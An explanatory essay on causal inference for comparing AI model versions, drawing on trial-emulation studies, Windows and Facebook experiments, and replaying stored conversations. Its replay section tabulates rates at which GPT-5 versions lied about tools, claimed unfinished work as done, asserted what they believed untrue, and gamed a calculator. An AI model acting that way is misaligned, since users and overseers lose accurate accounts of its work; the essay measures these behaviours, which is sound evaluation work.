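*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes how the RCT-DUPLICATE project imitated 32 randomised drug trials using American insurance records. For each trial, the researchers found people who had just started one of the drugs, matched them on more than 100 characteristics recorded before they started it, and registered a protocol before comparing outcomes.

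They later sorted the trials by how closely the records had allowed them to imitate the design:

| | All 32 trials | 16 closely imitated | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Agreement on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

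The 75% in the second row counts agreement loosely. It includes 19% with only partial agreement, where the database study met the trial's standard for "no worse" but may have suggested that the drug was better. The overall correlation also depends on a few trials, since leaving out one or two gave values from 0.44 to 0.86.

Matching often removed a lot of bias. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio for heart attacks and similar events was 0.87. The insurance records gave a ratio of 0.57 before matching and 0.82 after.

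Across all the trials, the errors nearly cancelled out, but individual results varied widely. The reported limits imply that a database estimate could be from about a third lower to nearly 50% higher than the trial's, partly because of chance in both studies. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which covers 29 earlier reviews, found a similar pattern. The typical difference from trials was small, but 43% of the differences were "extreme" by the paper's definition. An analyst studying one model release can't count on errors cancelling out.

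Some of the worst mismatches arose because the trial and the observational study measured different things. In IMPACT, a trial of treatments for chronic lung disease, the new treatment lowered the rate of the main outcome by 15%, while the insurance records showed a 13% rise. Unlike patients in ordinary care, people in the trial had to stop their usual medicine when the trial began, which can itself make the disease flare up. An A/B test of model versions could differ from a log in the same way if the test forces people to switch in the middle of a project, while most people in the log upgraded when it suited them.

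In three other comparisons, the mismatch probably came from the choice of comparison group. The trials compared newer diabetes drugs with a placebo. Insurance records contain no placebos, so the database studies used people starting a much cheaper, older class of drug instead. The researchers expected some bias because income affects both health and who gets an expensive drug. The trials found almost no effect, with hazard ratios of 1.02, 0.98 and 1.00. The database studies gave 0.90, 0.89 and 0.81, so the newer drugs looked protective in all three.

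Control outcomes were a poor guide to which trial imitations would agree with their trials. Of 35 control outcomes, 29 (83%) came out as expected. Five of the six imitations with unexpected control results still agreed well with their trials, while three of the four largest mismatches, including IMPACT, had the expected control result. A control outcome can reveal confounding, but it can't show that a trial and a database study have measured different effects.

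### Questions chosen because they were suitable

RCT-DUPLICATE is a best case because it included a trial only if insurance records could measure its treatments and main outcome, the important confounders were on record and balanced after matching, and there were enough patients. Wang and Schneeweiss call their trials "highly selected" and say that the sample is not representative. These are sensible criteria for choosing a question, but they mean that one should expect less than 75% agreement from an observational study picked at random.

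In slides published by Duke University (2022), a speaker made the related objection that designing a new study around a hypothetical trial is a "fundamentally different task" from repeating an existing one. Someone repeating a trial starts with a protocol that others have shown to be workable. An analyst comparing two model versions has to write the protocol, with no one to confirm afterwards whether it was good.

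A broader review found weaker agreement. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 pairs of trials and imitations from 49 studies. The correlation between their results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 pairs with close imitation. Closer imitations therefore agreed better with the trials in this wider set of studies too, although the set includes most of the RCT-DUPLICATE trials.

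Researchers usually know the trial's result before they imitate it, which could influence their choices even if they register a protocol. The review cites an earlier study of 16 cases in which the observational result came out before the trial. The observational studies markedly overestimated the treatments' effects on deaths, with a ratio of 1.31 between the two kinds of estimate. Those studies were not designed to imitate a trial, so not knowing the trial's result may not be the only reason they did worse. RCT-DUPLICATE included only two trials that were still running. Its database studies predicted their results well, with hazard ratios of 0.91 and 1.35 compared with 0.98 and 1.28 in the completed trials.

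### A Windows feature that some people chose and others were given

*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) describes a test much closer to a model release. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for two weeks on a random 2.6% of about 435,000 computers. Over the same two weeks, the feature was optional on another 445,000 similar computers, and the owners of 4.5% had turned it on.

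The researchers looked at two measures of how the computers performed. One was a general measure, and the other was the measure that the feature was meant to change. (Microsoft has not disclosed what the feature or the measures were.) The results for the general measure were:

| | Randomised computers | Computers with a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference, all computers | 0.433 | 1.208 |
| Raw difference after trimming | 0.309 | 0.552 |
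| Adjusted difference after trimming | 0.210 | 0.206 |

Trimming removed computers with a very low or very high estimated chance of having the feature on, mostly ones whose owners would almost never have chosen it. This step alone cut the raw figure by more than half. The last row adjusts the trimmed data using doubly robust estimation. Four other methods, including ordinary regression and matching, also gave estimates whose margins of error included the experimental result. Without trimming, only the doubly robust estimate's margin of error included it.

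How the researchers fitted their prediction models mattered as much as which method they used. A carefully tuned model gave an estimate of 0.206. A random forest (a common machine-learning method) left on its default settings gave −55, with a standard error of 84, because a few computers received enormous weights. A poorly tuned neural network did no better than the raw comparison. An analyst can avoid this kind of mistake without an experiment by checking how well each model predicts data it was not trained on.

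The close match in the table's last row is partly luck, because the margins of error, about 0.15 for the experiment and 0.11 for the other estimate, are much larger than the gap of 0.004. The experiment's result also halved after adjustment, which shouldn't happen if the randomisation worked perfectly. Of the computers given the feature, 11.5% had a history of light use, compared with 15.2% of the rest. With more than 11,000 computers in the smaller group, chance would rarely produce a gap of even one point. Perhaps a computer had to be in use to receive the feature. Whatever the reason, the experimental result used as the benchmark also depends on adjusting for usage.

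For the measure the feature was meant to change, no method reproduced the experiment's result. The experiment showed a 43% fall, while the best estimate from the optional group was 54%, about the same as with no adjustment. Young and Dillon suspect a missing confounder. Another possible reason is that the two groups had not used the feature for the same length of time. The feature had been available for months, so the people who chose it included established users who had tried it and kept it, while everyone in the experiment was new to it. Ray's argument against studying established users applies here too.

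Total usage was the most important confounder for the general measure because it predicted both who turned the feature on and how the computer performed. People who had turned it on used their computers for an average of 54 hours in two weeks, compared with 38 hours for the others. They were also more likely to have a history of heavy use (69% compared with 45%). That history was the best predictor of turning the feature on, but it added almost nothing to predictions of performance, so leaving it out would have done little harm.

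None of the recorded data predicted the targeted measure well. Among computers with the feature, the prediction model scored 0.54, where guessing scores 0.5. The researchers could have seen this warning sign without an experiment, but a sensitivity analysis would have misled them. It suggested that a weak hidden confounder could eliminate the general result, which was accurate, and that only an extremely strong one could eliminate the targeted result, which was off by a quarter. The analysis tested whether each effect could really be zero, and the targeted effect was far too large for that. Someone who only needed to know whether the feature lowered the measure would have got the right answer.

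### Facebook adverts

Estimates were much worse for adverts, despite far more data. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 Facebook experiments in which a random group of users could not see a particular company's adverts. The researchers ignored that group, as if there had been no experiment, and compared users who saw the adverts with users who could have seen them but didn't. They adjusted for more than 5,000 characteristics.

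They measured each advert's lift, which is the percentage increase in people taking some action because they saw it. The table gives the median lifts:

| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

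The adjustments helped. Double machine learning, the better method, came closer to the truth than the raw comparison about four times in five, but it removed at least 80% of the raw comparison's error in only 20–42% of cases, depending on the type of action. The data were also inadequate in an earlier comparison with 15 Facebook experiments, according to *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019).

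Gordon and colleagues blame missing data rather than the statistical methods. Facebook auctions each advertising space, and the outcome depends partly on its constantly updated prediction of how likely the user is to respond at that moment. The researchers had this prediction only from the first auction for each user, so they lacked much of the information that determined who saw the advert. They cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who placed bids through his own bidding system and so had detailed data on each one. His observational estimate matched the experiment's result.

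The estimates were worse for campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the company, and for campaigns that reached nearly everyone eligible. The second kind left few unexposed people for comparison, as happens late in a model rollout.

### Links that friends shared

In another test on Facebook, the observational comparison matched the randomised one much more closely. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, studied whether people are more likely to share a link after seeing a friend share it. Friends tend to like the same things, so they may share the same link without influencing each other. In the experiment, Facebook hid a small random selection of friends' links. Seeing the link made people 6.8 times as likely to share it.

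The researchers then replaced the randomised comparison group with ordinary users who had not seen the link, and adjusted for more and more data:

| What the estimate adjusted for | Times as likely to share | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5 | 320% too high |
| Age and gender | 22.5 | 231% too high |
| General activity on Facebook as well | 20.0 | 195% too high |
| Age, gender and earlier sharing from the same website | 8.9 | 31% too high |
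| All of these, and earlier sharing from 3,703 other websites | 7.4 | under 10% too high |

Adjusting for one well-chosen variable, the number of links from the same website a person had shared in the previous six months, removed about 90% of the bias. Adjusting for the thousands of other sharing records also helped but could not fully replace that variable, and the estimate without it was still 11.6.

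This worked only where people had a history to record. For websites that few people had shared before the study, every method left a similar, large bias. Eckles and Bakshy therefore warn against relying on such adjustments for new or rare behaviours.

### What predicts agreement?

These tests support four conditions that make agreement more likely, though not equally strongly.

The evidence that a good comparator helps is mixed. The three diabetes trials show how a poor one can create a false benefit. The NHS's *Emulating Randomized Clinical Trials with Nonrandomized Real-World Evidence Studies*, a summary of RCT-DUPLICATE's first ten results, reports that active comparators with similar uses improve validity. But in the review of 106 pairs, comparator quality did not clearly predict agreement, though the review was unlikely to detect an effect because only three pairs had a poor comparator.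 The study of shared links succeeded without an active comparator because it had the right historical data.

Detailed data from before the start help if they are closely related to the outcome. Adjusting for 5,000 characteristics removed less bias in Facebook's advert studies than adjusting for a single number did in the study of shared links. Eckles and Bakshy also describe two studies that randomly decided whether students would choose between a maths and a vocabulary exercise or be assigned one. In one, the researchers concluded that the choice of data mattered and the statistical method did not. However, the studies had only 445 and 202 participants, too few to establish that there was any bias to remove.

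The choice of when follow-up starts can change even the direction of a result. Wang and colleagues describe a Swedish study that imitated a trial of when to start dialysis. With follow-up starting at the same point as in the trial, the study found almost no difference in deaths, as the trial had. Conventional analyses of the same question, which were biased by timing and survival, reversed the association. Wang and colleagues also report that a reanalysis of RCT-DUPLICATE, *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, traced much of the disagreement between trials and observational studies to three features of the trials: treatment that began in hospital, where insurance records don't show it; usual medicines that patients had to stop; and effects that took time to appear.

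The advertising studies are the best evidence that it helps to record why a choice was made. Estimates based only on a summary of each user were far too high, but one study got the right answer using a record of every bid. This single success was on a much simpler system than Facebook's, so it shows that the approach can work but not that it usually will.

In the review of 106 pairs, neither registering a protocol nor following a reporting guideline was associated with better agreement. These practices help readers judge a study, but they can't make up for missing data.

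### Which of these do AI logs have?

| Condition | Usually present in AI logs? |
|---|---|
| A comparator with the same use | Yes, while a company offers two similar versions side by side; no, after it replaces one overnight |
| Rich, relevant data from before the start | For established accounts in a company's own log; rarely for new accounts or in public collections |
| A well-defined start | Yes, if the log records the version and settings for every request |
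| A recorded reason for the choice | Seldom when a person chose; possible when a router, default or usage limit did |

AI logs therefore record when people used each version better than they record why. When someone upgrades once and stays, the comparison resembles the Windows test, and the account's history may capture much of what matters. When someone picks a version for each task, the comparison is closer to the advertising test, because the choice depends on details of the moment that a summary of the user leaves out. The prompt supplies some of those details, which is more than Gordon and colleagues had, but it doesn't show how hard the user expected the task to be.

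The closest equivalent to a person's earlier links from the same website is an account's earlier rate of the behaviour being studied. An analyst comparing how often two versions abandon tasks should adjust for how often each account's tasks were abandoned before the new version arrived. For common behaviours, this may remove much of the bias. For something as rare as calculator hacking, it will remove almost none, because nearly every account will have an earlier count of zero.

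## What can a small experiment or a replay add to the logs?

When an account's history can't correct a comparison, a company can still replay the same stored conversations with both versions, an option drug researchers lack. Because both versions get every request, the comparison no longer depends on who chose which version, for what or when. The main drawback is that no user sees the new answers, so a replay can't show how people would have reacted to them. A small randomised experiment can provide some of that information.

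### Running a new version on old conversations

Williams and colleagues used replay to forecast how often new GPT-5 versions would misbehave after release:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old version.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
3. Have the new version write the next answer.
4. Have a judge count each kind of bad answer.
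5. After the release, have the same judge count them in real traffic.

An analyst who wants to compare versions, not just forecast, should replay both. Comparing the new version's replayed answers with the old version's logged ones would mix the effect of the version with any difference between the replay software and the live product. Replaying a version on its own conversations also provides a negative control, because the replayed rates should match the logged ones.

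The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real traffic | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not done | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning marked as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

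OpenAI reports that the median replay forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across three releases and 20 behaviours. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2. Replay came closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, but nobody knows before a release which behaviours those will be.

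The calculator-hacking forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and found that most of their largest errors came from differences between the replay and the live product. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So changes in what people asked for mattered less than the quality of the replay, at least between these releases.

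For sexual content, replay gave the wrong direction of change at all three releases, including the GPT-5.2 release described earlier. With GPT-5.4, the replayed rate fell from 100 to 92, while the real rate rose from 89 to 110. Two of the three real changes were small, so chance may partly explain the errors.

### What a replay leaves out

In a replay of a long conversation, the new version takes over after the old version has written all the earlier answers and the user has responded to them. The conversation might have gone differently with the new version from the start, so replay estimates only the effect on the next answer. Replay also leaves out the prompts people would have written for the new version, and prompts adapted in this way contributed to the gain in Jahani and colleagues' image experiment.

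In preliminary tests, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. This suggests that simulating one turn may be enough for behaviours that a judge can see in a single chat answer, such as sycophancy, but it is weaker evidence for behaviours that appear only in long sessions, such as an agent giving up after two hours.

Agent sessions are harder to replay because the files and websites the agents used have changed since the original session. Rebuilding the original environment exactly is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier commands and results, and read-only access to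 network services.

To test the realism, they showed a third model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session. It picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them (guessing would give 50%). Realistic sessions could still have the wrong rate of misbehaviour, so a more direct check is to replay GPT-5.4 on its own sessions. The replayed rates were close to the real ones, just about within the margin of error.

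Replay also needs enough conversations for the behaviour to appear. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages. The study left out business accounts, developers' own software and conversations with attached files, so its rates may not apply to them.

People outside an AI company can replay public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran five OpenAI models on about 100,000 WildChat conversations. For the three releases that Williams and colleagues studied, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. But Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most connected with agents' work as for the rest. WildChat's conversations are mostly short and date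 from 2023 and 2024, so few of them resemble a modern agent session.

### Adding a small experiment

Jin and Syrgkanis divide the comparison into two questions, what each model would have written and how people would have rated it. Replay can answer the first, and a small randomised experiment can answer the second.

Their causal graph has five variables:

- X, the recorded context, such as the prompt
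- U, the user's unrecorded state, such as taste or skill
- A, the model
- M, the answer
- Y, the outcome, such as a rating from 0 to 1

In the log, U confounds the comparison because it affects both which model is used (A) and the outcome (Y). The model affects the outcome only through its answer (A → M → Y), and U does not directly affect the answer (M). X can affect all the other variables.

The theorem needs five assumptions:

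1. The experiment picks the model at random.
2. A replayed model writes the same range of answers as it would in live use, and the experiment could have produced all of them.
3. The same person in the same context would rate the same answer equally in the log, in the experiment and in future use.
4. For a given context and model, the user's hidden state doesn't affect the answer.
5. The experiment's contexts are typical of those the analyst cares about.

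The value of a model is then an average of averages:

r(x, m) = average outcome in the experiment for answer m in context x

q(x, a) = average of r(x, m) over the answers that model a writes in context x

μ(a) = average of q(x, a) over all contexts

The proof takes four steps. By assumptions 1 and 4, the people who rate a given answer in the experiment are typical of everyone in that context, so r is free of confounding. By assumption 3, r also holds outside the experiment. By assumption 2, the replay shows how often each model would write each answer, and averaging r over those answers gives q. By assumption 5, averaging q over the experiment's contexts gives μ.

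Suppose half of all readers prefer short summaries and half prefer long ones. The first group likes 90% of short summaries and 40% of long ones, and the second likes 50% and 60%. Averaged over both groups, r is 70% for short summaries and 50% for long ones. Model A writes a short summary 80% of the time and model B 30% of the time. Their true values are:

- A: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%
- B: 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50% = 56%

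Now suppose that 90% of the readers who prefer short summaries choose A, and 90% of the others choose B. The log then shows 77% for A and 57% for B, twice the true gap. Replay alone would not correct this if the analyst scored the new summaries with ratings from the log. Most readers in the log chose the style they liked, so short summaries would score 77% and long ones 54%, both too high.

Replay and the experiment are enough to identify each model's value, because the formula doesn't use the log. The log can only make the estimate more precise.

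The theorem covers only models that were in the experiment, so comparing the randomised groups directly would also give an unbiased answer. Replay adds precision, because one rating helps to score similar answers from every model. Replay can also show which model is better for a particular kind of request.

A replay can replace the experiment when the outcome is a label that a judge gives after reading only the conversation, because the user's hidden state can't affect that label. For example, a faithful replay with an accurate judge is enough to compare how sycophantic two versions' next answers are. Outcomes that depend on the person, such as satisfaction or cancelling an account, need an experiment.

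### Six ways to use the log

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six methods of predicting ratings. In the first benchmark, 20 systems summarised 48 news articles, and a language model scored the summaries. The researchers weighted the scores to represent four types of user, then simulated both the log and the experiment by sampling from the stored summaries. Each method had to pick the best system for each article. The last column shows how much more quality each method lost than the best method in each of 48 settings.

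| Method | Use of the log | Average rank | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Fits log and experiment together, with weights chosen by testing on the experiment | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| OBS-Only | Uses only the log | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | Ignores the log | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | Predicts from the log, then corrects with the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| CVCI-Residual | Predicts from the log, then fits the remaining error to both sources | 4.40 | 24.0% |
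| Representation-EXP | Learns from the log only which features to look at | 5.62 | 77.6% |

The differences among the first four are small. EXP-Only ignores the log, but with 20 experimental ratings it lost an average of 0.0170 points of quality when the log had 2,000 rows and 0.0140 when it had 20,000. That difference is presumably due to chance, and it is larger than most of the gaps between the leading methods. With 200 experimental ratings, EXP-Only did slightly better than every method that used the log.

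Someone comparing two versions usually cares more about each version's average than about the best choice for each article, and the methods rank differently when judged on averages. Representation-EXP, the worst method in the table, had the smallest typical error in estimating averages (0.020, compared with 0.048 for both CVCI and OBS-Only and 0.084 for EXP-Only).

The second benchmark used stored attempts to fix real software bugs. The reward for each attempt depended on whether the fix worked and on qualities such as the size of the change. Representation-EXP was among the best methods when the weight on a working fix was low, but the methods based on the log did better than it once that weight passed about 0.25. No method was best throughout, and the simulated choices give little evidence of how strong confounding is among real users. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming any decision with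 a live randomised test.

### Why the theorem stops after one answer

Assumption 4 fails in a conversation of several turns. Suppose both versions' first answers contain a bug. An expert replies with the exact line at fault, and a beginner writes "still broken". The second answer depends on the user's skill, which is part of U. Including the user's second message in the recorded context doesn't solve this for the whole conversation, because the first answer influenced that message.

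An analyst can still study the next answer at one fixed point in a conversation. To learn which version leads to better conversations or finished projects, the company has to assign each person one version and let them keep it.

### Fixed messages and live traffic for GPT-5

The GPT-5 system card contains three kinds of evidence. The results below compare GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5's fast model.

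| Evidence | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed messages that could draw out sycophancy | Score fell from 0.145 to 0.052 | Difference on those messages |
| Early A/B tests on live traffic | Sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users | Effect of giving real users the new model, including any early change in what they wrote |
| Prompts representative of production | Answers with a major factual error fell from 20.6% to 11.6% | Difference on a typical mix of requests |

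The score on fixed messages fell by 64%, close to the A/B result, but the two figures measure different things. The fixed-message score is an average over messages chosen because they could cause trouble, so 0.052 doesn't mean that 5.2% of ordinary answers are sycophantic. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so a good result on a similar test is less surprising than one with real users. The A/B tests are the stronger evidence, although OpenAI called them preliminary and gave no margin of error.

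Like a replay, the comparison of factual errors removes differences in what people asked, but the versions' answers still differ in how many claims they contain. According to OpenAI, the fast model made 5.9 correct claims per answer and GPT-4o made 6.8. Answers with a major error became 44% less common, while the share of claims with any error fell by only 26%. Some of the improvement per answer may therefore come from the fast model making fewer claims.

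AI labs still rely heavily on difficult requests picked from production. OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from production and from human testers. Such a test can show which version handles hard cases better, but not how often users will get a bad answer.

### The 65–80% improvement of October 2025

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that responses falling short of OpenAI's standards became 65–80% less common. The figure compares estimated rates in production traffic with those for the 15 August version. OpenAI doesn't describe any random assignment or any adjustment for changes in users or their conversations.

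Besides updating the model, OpenAI had begun to send sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. On 28 September, five days before the update, Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that OpenAI had started testing a router that could switch models for a single sensitive message. For self-harm, OpenAI links the 65% fall to "additional safeguards and the improved model". The figure may fairly describe what users received, but it can't show how much the new weights contributed.

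OpenAI also published two other kinds of evidence:

| | Mental health | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic, compared with August | 65% fewer poor responses | 65% fewer | About 80% fewer |
| Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations, compared with GPT-4o | 39% fewer | 52% fewer | 42% fewer |
| Automated test of difficult conversations, compared with the previous GPT-5 | Failures fell from 73% to 8% | From 23% to 9% | From 50% to 3% |

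The clinicians' ratings hold the conversations fixed but use an older model as the baseline, so they don't directly confirm the production figure. The automated tests compare the right versions but probably exaggerate the improvement. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that existing models did not yet handle well. If two equally good models each fail on a different 10% of requests, the first will fail 100% of a test made only from its own failures, and the second will fail 0%.

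These conversations are also rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably. Replaying the same stored conversations through the August and October models, with the same judge and safeguards, would have isolated the model's effect on the next answer.

### When a router records its probabilities

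If software picks the model partly at random and logs the probability it used, an analyst can correct for the software's choices without an experiment or a replay. This method, called inverse-propensity estimation, is the same weighting used earlier for differences in task mix, except that the analyst knows the probabilities instead of estimating them. To estimate one model's failure rate, the analyst counts each of its failures as 1 divided by the logged probability of choosing that model for that request, adds these up, and divides the total by the number of requests to all models.

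Suppose a router classifies 8,000 requests as simple and 2,000 as complex. It sends 5% of the simple ones and 90% of the complex ones to a reasoning model, and the rest to a fast model.

| | Fast model: failures | Reasoning model: failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 152 of 7,600 | 4 of 400 |
| Complex requests | 40 of 200 | 180 of 1,800 |
| Raw failure rate | 2.5% | 8.4% |
| Weighted failures | 152 / 0.95 + 40 / 0.1 = 560 | 4 / 0.05 + 180 / 0.9 = 280 |
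| Corrected failure rate | 5.6% | 2.8% |

In the raw log, the reasoning model appears to fail more than three times as often as the other model, but it actually fails half as often. The correction makes the estimate less precise because each of the reasoning model's four failures on simple requests counts as 20. The margin of error on its 2.8% failure rate is about 0.8 percentage points.

The probability of choosing each model must be recorded when the router makes its choice, because the company may retrain the router later. Every request also needs some chance of going to each model. If users can override the router, the analyst should group requests by the model the router randomly picked. Otherwise, users' reasons for switching will bias the comparison again.

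Even known probabilities don't guarantee a precise estimate. When Jin and Syrgkanis added a doubly robust correction based on 100 to 800 randomised ratings, it cut the log-only method's error from 0.048 to 0.039 but nearly doubled the experiment-only method's error, from 0.084 to 0.161.

### Keeping a small share of traffic random

A company could assign the version at random for, say, 1% of its traffic all year. Every release would then have a fair comparison group from the same dates, including the weeks before anyone complained. The company could also run its usual analysis on the other 99% and see how far the result was from the randomised one. Over several releases, this would show how much to trust the logs for questions that the random share is too small to answer.

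Randomising 1% of traffic is enough for a large service. Suppose it produces 10 million answers a day and splits the random share equally between two versions, giving 50,000 answers to each. If calculator hacking doubled from 35 to 70 per 100,000 answers, an 80% chance of detecting the change would require about 67,000 independent answers per version, or less than two days' traffic. But a business that runs 1,000 agent tasks a week would need about 24 weeks to compare abandonment rates of around 4% to within half a percentage point, even if it randomised every task. Newer versions might have replaced both by then.

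The company also has to decide whether to randomise requests or accounts. Assigning each request to a version separately gives more independent data, but most people will rarely get the other version, so the results will show how it affects the next answer but little about how users adapt to it. Assigning each account to one version for several weeks captures adaptation and whole projects, but it needs more traffic because one person's sessions resemble each other.

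Some users in an experiment will get a version they didn't want. Switching versions mid-project could also cause failures of its own, so it is better to assign a version when a project starts. The company has to keep the old version running, which takes computing power it could use for something else. If users can opt out, the results will apply only to those who stay in.

Randomising is hardest to justify when a worse answer could do serious harm. If a company believes its new version is safer for people thinking about suicide, it shouldn't send some of them to the old one just to measure the difference. It can leave these conversations out of the experiment and replay them instead, so that no one in distress receives the worse answer.
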